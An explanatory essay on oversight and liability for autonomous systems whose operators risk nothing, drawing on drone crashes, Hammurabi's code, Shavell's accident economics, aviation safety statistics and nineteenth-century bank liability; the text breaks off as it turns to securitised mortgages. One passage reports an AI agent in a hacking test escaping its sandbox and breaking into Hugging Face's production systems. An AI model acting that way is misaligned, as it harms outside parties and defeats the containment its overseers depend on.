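# Oversight of autonomous systems whose operators bear no personal risk from their failures

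## What does it mean for an operator to have nothing at risk?

An operator is the person or software that makes the moment-to-moment decisions in running a machine or carrying out a task. Pilots, drivers and ship captains have usually travelled with the machines they controlled, so a mistake that wrecked the machine could also injure or kill them. Remote control removed that danger for some human operators. Software has even less at risk, because a program that flies a drone, drives a taxi or manages a computer network has no body, savings, liberty or career to lose. Regulators, insurers and engineers now have to work out how much the safety of older technologies depended on the operator's personal risk, and what can replace that risk where it is missing.

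### One kind of failure, three operators

Suppose a pilot accidentally shuts off the fuel to her engine. If she is aboard, she and her passengers go down with the aircraft. The crash may also kill people on the ground. The aircraft's owner or insurer usually pays for the damage, and the injured may sue the pilot or her estate. If she survives, the aviation authority can take away her licence, her employer can dismiss her, and in a bad enough case a prosecutor can charge her.

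In April 2006, a pilot on the ground was flying a Predator B, a 10,000-pound turboprop drone, on a surveillance mission for US Customs and Border Protection near Nogales, Arizona, when his control console froze. Guzzetti and Schulze (2008), who both worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describe the crash in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The pilot switched control to a second, nearly identical console. A lever on that console adjusted the camera while the pilot flew from the first console, but controlled the engine once he switched to the second. The lever was in its middle position, which locked the camera's iris before the switch and cut off the engine's fuel after it. A checklist required the pilot to match the levers before switching, but he did not consult it. The engine stopped, and he could see that the drone was losing height but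 not why. It crashed less than 100 yards from a large house.

Nobody was hurt at Nogales, but Customs and Border Protection, and so the taxpayer, lost an aircraft. The pilot had a job and a reputation to lose, but he was never in physical danger.

CHIRP, a British charity that collects safety reports, describes a drone accident in which software made a decisive error. A company was testing an update that let the drone track and follow by sight in automatic mode. The software commanded more thrust than level flight needed, and the drone went out of control and came down on two unoccupied parked light aircraft. A remote pilot was on duty with two people assisting him, and human and procedural factors also contributed to the accident. The company afterwards made thirteen safety changes.

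If that flight had no remote pilot, most of the answers would be the same. Bystanders could still get hurt, and the company would still have to compensate the owners of the parked aircraft. An authority could fine the company or ground its fleet. But there would be no pilot to discipline, and the software that commanded the thrust would lose nothing.

Regulators have been slow to permit aircraft to fly without a pilot in control. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, held that every drone sharing civil airspace would need a pilot in control and that it would not permit autonomous operations, as Hobbs notes in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*. But the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, defines unmanned aircraft to include both those that someone controls from elsewhere and those that follow a program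 without intervention, according to a passage quoted in *Introduction to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*.

Whether an operator is in danger depends on how control is arranged, and it can change during a flight. In *Remote control*, Joslin discusses airliners with one pilot aboard and a second on the ground, who would take over if the first collapsed. The person deciding how much risk to accept on behalf of a cabin full of passengers would then be someone a crash could not hurt.

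### The terms

The responsible company is the firm that builds or deploys a system and is legally answerable for it. At Nogales, this was a government agency. Third parties are people whom a failure can harm but who have no control over the machine. They include the household near the crash site and the passengers in Joslin's airliner, even though the passengers bought tickets. Exposure is the share of a failure's harm that falls on the operator. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and it may fall on the operator, the responsible company or both.

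Certification is official approval of a machine or design against stated requirements. Licensing is official permission for a person or organisation to operate, which the authority can withdraw. The Nogales crash involved failures relevant to both. The same lever controlled a camera at some times and could cut off fuel to the engine at others, a design defect that certification is meant to catch. The skipped checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the control station concerned the pilot's fitness to fly, which is a matter for licensing. The NTSB included the instructor's absence in its finding of probable cause.

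American usage blurs this distinction because the FAA issues "certificates" to pilots and companies as well as aircraft. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* counts seven drone operators that the agency has "certificated" under Part 135, its rules for commercial carriers. Those seven are licensed companies in the vocabulary just given.

The meaning of "operator" varies between sources. Guzzetti and Schulze use it for Customs and Border Protection, which owned the drone, and write that the operator accepted repeated console failures as routine. Section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes instead deems an automated driving system, once engaged, to be the operator of the vehicle, whether or not a person is inside.

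The difference matters in practice in the FAA's proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the sight of any pilot. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls the proposal a "corporate responsibility model" because it assigns safety to the operator organisation instead of to individuals. The organisation would appoint an operations supervisor and, under the supervisor, flight coordinators to oversee individual flights. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes the change as a better match for the way companies already run their drones. Coordinators would send high-level commands and leave the flying to automation. Industry groups objected that this effectively rules out traditional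 control by a pilot (DLA Piper, 2025).

The "operator" in Part 108 is a company, and software makes most of the moment-to-moment decisions. The person between them would have no certificate for the FAA to revoke, though she could still lose her job. The rule is not yet final. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 and that the text had been under White House review since July. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a senior transport official said the final rule will be very much what the public has already seen.

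Below, "operator" means the person or software that makes the moment-to-moment decisions. Where a law uses the word to mean a company, this is noted.

### What an operator can lose

An operator can be exposed to four kinds of risk. Bodily exposure is the risk of injury or death. Financial exposure is the risk to the operator's own money from damages, fines or lost pay. Legal exposure is the risk of being sued or prosecuted, and professional exposure is the risk to a licence, job or reputation. Legal and financial exposure overlap, but a pilot can be sued without losing money if the employer's insurer pays the whole judgment.

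| Exposure | Pilot aboard | Pilot on the ground | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Injury or death in the crash | None from the crash | None |
| Financial | Damages beyond insurance, lost pay | The same | None: it owns nothing |
| Legal | Lawsuit, fine, prison | The same | None: courts act against companies and people |
| Professional | Licence, job, reputation | Job and reputation, and a licence where the rules require one | None: the company may alter or withdraw it |

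The remote pilot's column shows why the kinds of exposure need to be kept separate. He lacks one of the four kinds but may have the other three in full, like surgeons, air traffic controllers and auditors, so it is wrong to describe him, as people sometimes do, as having nothing at risk. In the United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe*, Tshilidzi Marwala points out that doctors can lose their licences, directors their posts and fraudulent executives their freedom, while an algorithm has no career, reputation or conscience through which a consequence could reach it. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that an AI system cannot be sued, imprisoned or made to feel remorse.

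Some harms fall outside the four kinds. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* examines moral injury among the crews of armed military drones. Moral injury is the lasting psychological harm of having acted against one's own ethical beliefs, and these crews may suffer it even though they face no enemy fire. It does not count as exposure here because it need not follow from a failure, and can result from a strike that goes exactly to plan. Still, it shows that human operators working at a physical distance remain open to harms that software does not share.

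Physical danger restrains only an operator who wants to live. Joslin makes an exception for the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain. A pilot on the ground with the power to disable the cockpit controls might have saved everyone aboard.

### From the builder's penalty to "shared fate"

The oldest famous rule on the subject concerns builders, who were in no physical danger from their own mistakes. It appears in the law code that King Hammurabi of Babylon issued in the eighteenth century BC (translated by L. W. King and reproduced in Fordham University's Ancient History Sourcebook). Under law 229, a builder was to die if a house he had built badly collapsed and killed its owner. Under law 230, if the collapse killed the owner's son, the builder's son was to die. The builder owed the owner a slave for any slave killed, and if goods were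 ruined, he had to pay compensation and rebuild the house at his own expense.

Hammurabi's Code required that a builder be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. His work did not require him to be in the house after he finished it, so the law created a personal risk he would not otherwise have faced. It did the same for physicians, who lost their hands if a patient died from a large incision. If the collapse killed the owner's son, the penalty was the death of the builder's son, who had made no decision at all. That penalty could deter the builder only because he would grieve for his son.

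Sailors came under milder rules. A careless sailor who wrecked a hired boat had to replace it, and one who sank a ship but then refloated it paid half its value. When a merchant ship ran into a ferryboat and wrecked it, the master of the merchant ship had to compensate the ferry's owner for the boat and everything lost with it. Because the master was also aboard and could drown, he is an early model of an operator who risked both his life and legal liability.

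Hammurabi's code also covered oxen, which chose their own movements and could not pay for the harm they did. If an ox gored someone to death in the street, its owner owed nothing unless the ox was known to gore and he had neither bound its horns nor tied it up. In that case, he owed half a mina of silver for the death of a free man. The person who could have restrained the animal was liable, but only if he had reason to know it was dangerous.

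We do not know how strictly Babylonian courts applied these laws. According to the commentary that accompanies the translation, no evidence survives of how the authorities carried out the criminal penalties. The code is good evidence that lawmakers thought of tying the maker's fate to the user's, but nobody can say whether it made Babylonian houses sturdier.

In aviation, "shared fate" means that the operator is aboard and suffers the crash. The field needed a term for this only when pilots began to fly aircraft from the ground. An early use in drone research appears in a 2008 paper by James Hing and Paul Oh of Drexel University, part of the collection introduced by *Guest Editorial for the Special Volume On Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (Valavanis, Oh and Piegl, 2008). Hing and Oh credited the term to conversations with cognitive psychologists about the hypothesis that a pilot on the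 ground often manoeuvres too aggressively, and so makes a crash more likely, because he does not share the aircraft's fate. They built a moving cockpit to pass the drone's motions on to its pilot, and planned to test whether the sensation changed how much risk he took.

A tilting seat gives a remote pilot some of the feeling of being aboard, but a crash still can't injure him. Joslin proposes a similar approach called "virtual shared fate", which adds vibration, engine noise and even the smell of smoke to the control station. If such devices work, part of what the onboard pilot had was information and vividness, which engineers can supply without endangering anyone. Hobbs lists the effect of missing shared fate on pilots' decisions among the open questions of his field. The term is still in use, and the trade site DRONELIFE (2026) lists the "absence of shared fate" as a factor that worsens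 the narrowing of attention in drone pilots.

### Where the gap lies

When an autonomous system fails, the loss nearly always falls on the responsible company, an insurer or, if neither pays, the victim. Whatever chose the action faces no consequence. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry" and illustrates it with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was running a hacking test on an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself. The agent escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability and, while looking for solutions to the test, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

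No human directed those actions one by one, but people at OpenAI had made them possible by telling the system to pursue advanced exploits, lowering its tendency to refuse such work, and relying on containment that failed. Hugging Face suffered the intrusion, and OpenAI had to answer for it. The agent had nothing to lose at any of the 17,600 steps. Engineers can retrain such a system, restrict its tools or shut it down, as the drone company did with its thirteen changes, but DeBardeleben distinguishes such corrections from sanctions. A person may act differently because they expect a sanction, while a correction changes the machine afterwards.

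One objection is that an operator with nothing at risk is an ordinary piece of equipment, and the only task is to make sure that the right company pays. Nobody has ever held an autopilot or a pacemaker to account. Societies have instead regulated the makers and users of such devices, and the devices have often been very safe. DeBardeleben grants much of this but answers that a company's liability affects an action only through what the company does in advance, such as limiting what the system may access and checking its work before it takes effect.

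The disagreement depends on two factual questions. The first is whether personal risk made human operators safer, or whether their safety came mostly from training, good design and the removal of bad performers. The second is whether consequences for a company can affect decisions that software makes in a fraction of a second, with no employee watching.

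## Why would exposure to harm make an operator more careful?

Economists who study accident law assume that an operator takes care only as long as the losses she avoids for herself outweigh the time, effort or money it takes, so she will be more careful if she bears more of the harm herself. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of this theory. He was mainly interested in liability, where the loss is a court judgment, but the same reasoning applies to a pilot who could lose her life.

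### The model of care

The standard model, as Shavell (2005) sets it out in *Liability for Accidents*, starts from what the operator spends on care (x), the chance of an accident at that level of care (p(x)) and the harm an accident would do (H). More care lowers the chance of an accident, but each extra unit lowers it by less. Society pays for both the care and the accidents, so its expected cost is x + p(x)·H. An operator who bears only a share s of the harm faces a smaller sum:

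x + s·p(x)·H

She picks the level of care that makes this sum smallest. In the basic model she is also risk neutral, meaning she treats a 1% chance of losing $10,000 the same as a certain loss of $100.

Suppose an accident would do $10,000 of harm, and the operator can spend nothing, $10 or $30 on care. The table shows her total expected cost if she bears each of three shares of the harm, and then if her loss is capped at $2,000. The cheapest choice in each column is in bold.

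| Cost of care | Chance of accident | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 | Loss capped at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $100 | $50 | **$10** | $20 |
| $10 | 0.4% | $50 | **$30** | $14 | **$18** |
| $30 | 0.1% | **$40** | $35 | $31 | $32 |

An operator who bears all the harm spends $30 on care rather than $10, because the extra $20 reduces her expected loss by $30. If she bears half the harm, the same $20 saves her only $15, so she spends $10. If she bears a tenth, even the first $10 saves her only $6, so she spends nothing, and accidents are ten times as likely as when she bore all the harm.

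In this example her choice changes only when her share crosses two-thirds or one-sixth, so a small cut in exposure may make no difference. If she could adjust her spending on care in tiny steps, every cut would lead her to spend less. She would spend until the last dollar of care saved her only one dollar. If she bore half the harm, another dollar of care at that point would still prevent two dollars of harm.

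Full exposure does not produce the greatest possible care. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example of an accident that would cause a loss of 100. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance of the accident from 15% to 10%, while high care costs 6 and cuts it to 8%. The cost of care plus expected accident losses is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care. An injurer who pays for both therefore chooses moderate care and accepts some accidents that she could have prevented.

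The prediction of no care at all is also too pessimistic, since most people would rather not kill a stranger even if they would lose nothing by it. Shavell allows for altruism in his account of what people value. The model isolates the part of care that depends on the operator's own losses.

### When the loss has a ceiling

Someone who cannot pay for the harm she causes is "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 of assets will treat an accident that makes her liable for $100,000 like one that makes her liable for $30,000, because she cannot lose more than she has. If her assets are low enough, liability gives her no reason to take any care.

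The last column of the table shows that with only $2,000 to lose, the operator drops from the highest level of care to the middle one. She would take no care with less than about $1,667 at stake, and would choose the highest level only with more than about $6,667 at stake.

If an accident would do $10,000 of harm, an operator who bears a fifth of the harm and an operator whose liability has a ceiling of $2,000 both stand to lose $2,000, so they take the same care. If the harm rises to $100,000, the operator who bears a fifth stands to lose $20,000 and switches to the highest level of care. The operator with the ceiling takes the same care as before, although $20 more of care would now prevent $300 of expected harm. For this reason, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, disagree with earlier writers who treated injurers who cannot pay and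 injurers whom nobody sues as much the same problem.

A ceiling on what an operator can be made to pay weakens her incentive most for precautions against the worst accidents. Suppose the ceiling is $2,000, and for $5 she could fit a device that cut the harm from $10,000 to $5,000. She would pay $2,000 either way, so she would gain nothing by fitting it. Shavell's example is a second concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which would reduce the harm only in a catastrophe that had already bankrupted the plant's owner.

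Death also limits how much an operator can lose, although that limit is much higher. A pilot who dies in a crash loses no more if 300 passengers die with her. If a cargo pilot and an airline captain face the same chance of a fatal crash, fear for their own lives gives both the same reason to be careful, even though the captain's crash would kill far more people. That fear also gives the captain no reason to improve the emergency exits at the back of the cabin, or to worry about a loose panel that could fall on someone below without endangering the aircraft. The motivation to address those risks has to come from conscience, professional pride, the airline or the regulator.

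The ceiling matters less if the operator can avoid the whole loss by meeting a standard. Under the negligence rule, the usual rule in accident law, an injurer pays only if she took less care than the court considers due. If a court set due care at the $30 level in the example, the operator would meet it once she had more than $5,000 to lose, instead of $6,667. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) qualifies this advantage, since which rule produces more care depends on whether the injurer spends money or effort on care.

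Shavell considers several remedies. The law can keep people without enough assets out of a dangerous activity, although this also excludes some whose activity would do more good than harm. It can threaten prison, which can deter people with no money but is expensive to impose. It can also make someone else pay, such as an employer with control over the operator. This last remedy, called vicarious liability, is why the responsible company matters so much when the operator owns nothing.

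Compulsory liability insurance has a less certain effect because people may take less care when someone else bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care if the insurer can observe how careful its customers are and set premiums to match, but reduces care if it can't. In the 1986 model, fully insured people whose insurer cannot observe them take no care. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because of moral hazard.

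### Five functions of exposure

Exposure to harm can make an operation safer in five ways. It gives the operator a reason to be careful, holds her attention, removes bad operators, makes her willing to refuse a dangerous job, and gives other people a signal they can believe.

The model describes how exposure to harm motivates an operator to be careful. This motive matters most where the operator knows things that nobody else can check. The risk writer Nassim Taleb and the philosopher Constantine Sandis use Hammurabi's builder as their example in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013). They argue that a builder always knows more than his client or an inspector about where he cut corners, and that the foundations are the best place to hide it. The threat of death if the house collapses and kills its owner gives him a reason to build even the foundations properly.

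Taleb and Sandis also show that someone without exposure may have an incentive to create hidden dangers. They consider a manager who receives a cut of the profit in every good period until the first big loss ends his job. If F is the chance of a good period, he can expect about F/(1−F) good periods before the loss. That is 9 if F is 90%, and 99 if F is 99%. This number does not depend on the size of the final loss, so he gains by exchanging frequent small losses for a rare enormous one, even if his clients end up worse off overall.

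The second function, attention, concerns care that leaves no evidence. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, which no court can find out. A driver who wants only to avoid a finding of negligence therefore has no reason to look often, but a driver who bears the loss regardless of fault, or who could die, does. Nobody can control their attention at every moment, because people sneeze and their minds wander, but Shavell argues that a driver can control her general habit of attention.

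Legal exposure can even lead people to focus on the wrong things. A doctor who has listened carefully to a patient's heart may order an unnecessary electrocardiogram because it leaves a record. In Shavell's example, courts misjudge a person's care by one level a third of the time in either direction. Moderate care would be best for society, but people take high care because a mistaken finding against them would cost more than the extra care. Physical risk does not have this problem, since whether a pilot crashes does not depend on what the pilot can prove.

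Exposure to harm removes bad operators even when they do not respond to incentives. Taleb and Sandis complain that economists treat exposure only as encouragement or deterrence and overlook this filtering. A bad driver who shares the danger of the road eventually leaves it and stops killing others, and a bad forecaster who bets his own money goes bankrupt, even if neither learns anything.

Accidents can make a group of operators more careful by removing the careless ones, but how well this works depends on how often accidents happen. If half the operators are careless and crash on 1% of trips, the other half are careful and crash on 0.1%, and one crash ends a career, then after 100 trips about 37% of the careless operators and 90% of the careful ones are still working. The careless share has fallen from half to 29%. But if careless operators crash only once in a million trips and a career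 lasts 10,000 trips, 99% of them will retire without a crash. In a field that is already fairly safe, someone therefore has to identify bad operators before they crash. Removal by accident is also brutal, because a bad operator's crash may kill other people too.

An operator decides whether to refuse a trip by comparing its total cost to her with its benefit. In the worked example, the lowest total cost of making the trip is $40 for an operator who bears all the harm, $30 for one who bears half and $10 for one who bears a tenth. If the trip is worth $35 to each of them, the first operator refuses and the other two go. Exposure to harm can therefore lead an operator to refuse a trip, which is a separate effect from making her more careful and requires that she be free to refuse.

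The negligence rule does little to limit how much of a risky activity an operator does. An operator who spends $30 on due care owes nothing for any accident that still happens, so she makes a trip worth $35 to her even though its full cost is $40. Shavell finds the same problem in safety regulation, which typically specifies how to carry out an activity but not how much of it to do. Making a second person liable can help. Shavell calls such people "gatekeepers", such as an architect who must certify that a hotel would survive an earthquake. If the architect shares the liability, he may refuse to certify the hotel, which then cannot open.

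The last function of exposure to harm is to signal to other people that the operator trusts the work. Taleb and Sandis say that helicopter mechanics should be ready to take random flights in the aircraft they maintain. Passengers who cannot inspect a gearbox can still see whether the person who repaired it is willing to fly. The flights need to be random because a mechanic who could choose his helicopter would only need to maintain that one well.

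Such a signal shows what the operator believes, and the operator may be wrong. Taleb and Sandis concede in a footnote that some overconfident chief executives invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. The audience also has to care about the danger. Shavell makes this point about warranties, which expose a manufacturer to the cost of its product's failures. If customers do not realise that an electric pencil sharpener can throw out splinters, they will not pay extra for a warranty that covers splinter injuries, and the manufacturer will not offer one.

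### Misjudged risks, seat belts and missing skill

In the model, the operator knows the chance of an accident, but Shavell himself doubts that people judge very small risks well. He suggests that customers may overestimate vivid dangers, such as plane crashes, and underestimate dangers that look harmless, with no general tendency in either direction. Operators know their machines better than customers do, but an operator who has never had an accident has little experience to help estimate a one-in-a-million chance.

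In the model, misjudging the risk has the same effect as changing the operator's share of the harm. An operator who bears the whole loss but thinks accidents are a tenth as likely as they are makes the same calculation as one in the s = 0.1 column, and takes no care. Increasing an operator's exposure would not help much if she thinks the accident will not happen. Conversely, an operator who bears half the harm but thinks accidents are twice as likely as they are will take exactly as much care as she should.

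This is a serious problem for exposure as a safeguard against rare disasters, and it weakens Taleb and Sandis's strongest claim, that exposure is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for anyone whose actions could harm others. Their argument explains well why people hide risks they know about, but it is less convincing for risks that operators do not recognise. Only the filter remains for those risks, and it is slow when accidents are rare.

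The best-known dispute about exposure concerns seat belts. In the 1970s Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that US safety rules had not reduced highway deaths, because drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled virtually all of the benefit. More dangerous driving follows directly from the model of care, because a seat belt reduces the driver's share of the harm but doesn't protect pedestrians.

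Suppose the driver would bear all $10,000 of the harm in the example, and a seat belt cuts it to $5,000. She then drops from the highest level of care to the middle one, which raises her chance of an accident from 0.1% to 0.4%. Her expected injuries double from $10 to $20, but she is still better off because she spends $20 less on care. If the belt cut the harm by only 30%, she would not change her driving, and her expected injuries would fall to $7. The theory therefore allows reduced care to cancel anywhere from none of the belt's protection to more than all of it, and only data can show which occurs.

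Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) looked at accident data over time and found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Peltzman's later position is compatible with a partial effect. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt*, he calls it ridiculous to describe him as opposed to seat belts and says his point was that any regulation will produce some kind of offsetting behaviour. If Crandall and Graham are right, drivers respond to their own danger, but not strongly enough to make protecting them a mistake. Whether operators who share the danger have better safety records is a separate empirical question.

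Exposure also cannot give an operator skill she lacks. Shavell allows for injurers who are "awkward or inept" and need more effort for each improvement in safety. If care cost the operator in the example five times as much, the three levels would cost her $0, $50 and $150. If she bore the whole loss, she would choose the middle level, for a total cost of $90, compared with $40 for a competent operator. She would still have four times as many accidents as the competent operator. She might give up the work because of her exposure, but only if she knew how bad she was at it.

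The drone crash at Nogales, where a misplaced lever cut off the engine's fuel, illustrates the difference between an operator's motive to be careful and his competence. If the pilot had been in danger himself, he might have been more likely to consult the checklist before he switched consoles. But fear would not have helped him work out why the engine had stopped. Training and a better console could have, whether or not he was aboard.

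### When regulation works better than liability

Personal exposure leaves decisions about care to the operator, while regulation requires certain precautions in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four conditions that determine which works better.

- **Knowledge.** Liability has the advantage if the people who run an activity understand its risks better than the authority does. Regulation has the advantage if the authority knows more.
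- **Ability to pay.** Regulation is better if the harm could exceed what the injurer owns.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation is better if injurers are likely to escape suit, for example because victims cannot trace the harm to its source.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper, because courts act only after an accident. Shavell (2012) makes the same point about negligence: since courts examine behaviour only when harm occurs, they can afford to examine it in more detail than a regulator could.

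The first two conditions often support opposite conclusions. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) studies a regulator who cannot tell high-risk operators from low-risk ones and must set one standard for all of them. Suppose one operator could do $10,000 of harm and another $1,000, with the same choices of care as before. Ideally, the first would spend $30 on care and the second nothing, for a total cost of $50. The regulator's best single standard is $10 of care for both, which is too lax for the first operator and too strict for the second, and raises the total cost to $64.

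Now suppose the regulator sets no standard and both operators are liable for the harm they do, up to a limit. If the limit is $2,000 each, the dangerous operator chooses the middle level of care and the safe one chooses none, at a total cost of $60, slightly better than under regulation. Lowering the limit to $1,000 each makes regulation much better, because neither operator then takes any care and the total cost rises to $110.

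Shavell finds that combining regulation with liability usually works best. The regulator sets a minimum standard for operators with too little to lose, and liability gives the most dangerous operators a reason to exceed it. The minimum can then be lower than it would be without liability. But when operators have very little at stake, liability gives them no reason to exceed the minimum, so only regulation can make them more careful.

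Software is at the far end of this range because it has no assets. Making it liable would not change its behaviour, so in Shavell's model a regulator's standard is better than liability. The responsible company does have assets, so the choice between liability and regulation depends on the same conditions as for any other injurer: how well it understands the risks, whether it can pay for the harm, and whether victims are likely to sue.

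## Are operators who share the danger in fact safer?

A fair test of whether sharing the danger makes operators safer would compare people who do the same work with the same skill and equipment, and differ only in how much they stand to lose. Such groups are rare, because people who accept more danger usually differ in other ways too. The best evidence comes from bankers and drivers whose exposure changed because of a change in the law. Aviation is a more familiar example, but nearly all pilots sit in the aircraft they fly, so it mainly shows how much safety can vary while the danger to the operator stays the same.

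### Private pilots and airline pilots

Private pilots and airline captains both share the danger of a crash, yet private flying in the United States has roughly a hundred times as many fatal accidents per hour as airline flying. The FAA (2026) gives a preliminary rate of 0.61 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for general aviation in fiscal year 2025. The NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* define general aviation as all civil flying outside the airlines and the smaller charter and commuter carriers. Most of it is private, though it also includes company jets and flying lessons. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports that the NTSB calculated a rate of 0.006 for US airlines between 2001 and 2017.

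The table also includes figures for earlier years from the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) and a part-year estimate from the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a body of officials and industry groups (GAJSC, 2026).

| Type of flying | Period | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Hours flown per fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| US general aviation | Fiscal 2019 | 0.95 | 105,000 |
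| US general aviation | Fiscal 2024 (preliminary) | 0.68 | 147,000 |
| US general aviation | Fiscal 2025 (preliminary) | 0.61 | 164,000 |
| US general aviation | Fiscal 2026, to 24 August (estimate) | 0.52 | 192,000 |
| US airlines | 2001–2017 | 0.006 | 16.3 million |

The airline figure is older than the others, but a newer one would still be far below the private rate. In 2025, a bad year for US airlines, 67 people died when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, and 14 died when an MD-11 freighter crashed at Louisville (NTSB, *Annual Report to Congress 2025*). US airlines fly roughly 20 million hours a year, so two fatal accidents come to about 0.01 per 100,000 hours, a sixtieth of the private rate.

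The two agencies also count differently. NTSB's *U.S. Civil Aviation Fatalities and Flight Activity Decreased in 2020* gives general aviation a rate of 1.049 for 2020, while the FAA's figure for fiscal year 2020 is 0.91. This 15% difference is small compared with a hundredfold gap.

Counting by the hour favours the airlines, because many accidents happen during take-off and landing, and an airliner spends more of its time cruising than a private plane does. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts by flight and reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million airline flights worldwide from 2021 to 2025. If the average private flight lasted an hour, private flying in the US would have one fatal accident per 164,000 flights, still 34 times the airlines' worldwide rate.

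Most of the safety gap between airline and private flying must come from something other than the danger to the pilot, which is at least as great in a small aircraft. An airliner has more than one engine and two pilots, who can catch each other's mistakes. Airline pilots face stricter licensing rules and regular retraining, and the airline's dispatchers can call off a flight in bad weather. A private pilot often flies alone in a single-engine aircraft and decides for herself whether the weather is good enough.

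The accidents suggest that skill and information matter a great deal. Pilot-related causes accounted for about 70% of the 929 accidents that non-commercial aeroplanes had in 2023, according to General Aviation News (2025). Of those accidents, 156 were fatal. AVweb's *GA Accident Rates Fall, Flights Increase* reports that landing has the most accidents, but that take-off, climb and flight into cloud stand out among the fatal ones. A pilot who has learned to fly only by looking outside can lose all sense of which way is up within a minute or so of entering cloud. She may know she is in mortal danger without knowing which way to turn.

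The safety committee has concentrated on practical remedies for such problems. Its working groups have studied loss of control, mechanical failure and crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and have produced 46 recommendations, including live weather cameras and an instrument that warns a pilot when the wing is close to losing lift. The fatal accident rate fell by 36% between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2025. Nobody has shown how much of that fall the committee caused, but greater personal danger cannot explain it, because pilots were just as exposed at the end of the period as at the beginning.

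An airline captain who damages an aircraft through carelessness may lose her livelihood, while most private pilots would lose a hobby, so some of the safety gap could reflect the added risk to airline pilots' careers. But safety also varies widely among airlines, whose pilots all risk both their lives and their careers. Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit have 0.98 accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 2.55 for the rest. Well-run airlines may be more likely to seek an audit, so the audit itself may explain only part of the difference. Either way, how an airline runs its flights seems to matter a good deal even when its pilots bear both risks.

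At these rates, accidents also remove bad pilots slowly. At the 2025 rate, someone who flies privately for 100 hours a year over 40 years has about a 2.4% chance of a fatal accident. A pilot three times as dangerous as average would still have about a 93% chance of completing those 40 years without one. An airline pilot who flies 20,000 hours at the airlines' rate has about a 0.1% chance of a fatal accident.

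### Bankers and their wives' money

In nineteenth-century New England, how much a banker's family would lose if his bank failed could depend on when he married. Under the old common law, a wife's movable property became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. Married women's property laws kept her property separate and protected it from his creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers in the same town could therefore run similar banks with very different amounts of family wealth at risk.

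Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to study banks between 1867 and 1880. A national bank's president had to be a shareholder, and if the bank failed, its shareholders could lose their shares and also have to pay up to the shares' face value.

Managers who married after a law took effect took more risk. They borrowed more for each dollar of their banks' own capital, made more loans that were risky or fraudulent, and took longer to admit that loans had gone bad. During the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878, their banks lost more capital and deposits.

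Bankers probably did not choose their wedding dates based on the risks their banks would later take. Age is a more serious problem, because men who married after a law passed tended to be younger, and younger men may take more risks anyway. But the New England states passed their laws at different times, which helps separate the effect of age from that of liability. Koudijs and colleagues also found the strongest effects among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. If youth alone explained the results, the size of the protected fortune should not have mattered. Men who married into money may still have differed from other bankers in ways that were not recorded.

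The bankers' behaviour fits Taleb and Sandis's argument that exposure matters most where outsiders can't check the work. Having less to lose affected whether bankers made fraudulent loans or hid losses, and depositors could not easily detect either.

As Shavell's model of care shows, more caution is not always better, and bankers with everything at stake might have refused to finance useful but risky ventures. The researchers looked for this effect in about 1,000 firms from the 1870 Census of Manufacturers, according to a summary from the Cato Institute, a US think tank. They studied the use of steam power, a new technology that needed a large investment up front. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties with more banking capital, but they were no more or less likely to use it where the bank presidents had married after a law changed how much they stood to lose. The extra risk apparently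 did not lead to more use of steam. Steam is only one technology, but the result gives some reason to think that the better-protected bankers were being reckless rather than enterprising.

### Loans that lenders could sell

A mortgage lender loses money if a borrower defaults, but it can pass most of that risk to a buyer by selling the loan. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, US lenders sold many of their subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) to firms that bundled them into securities for investors. This process, called securitisation, looks like a direct test of moral hazard.

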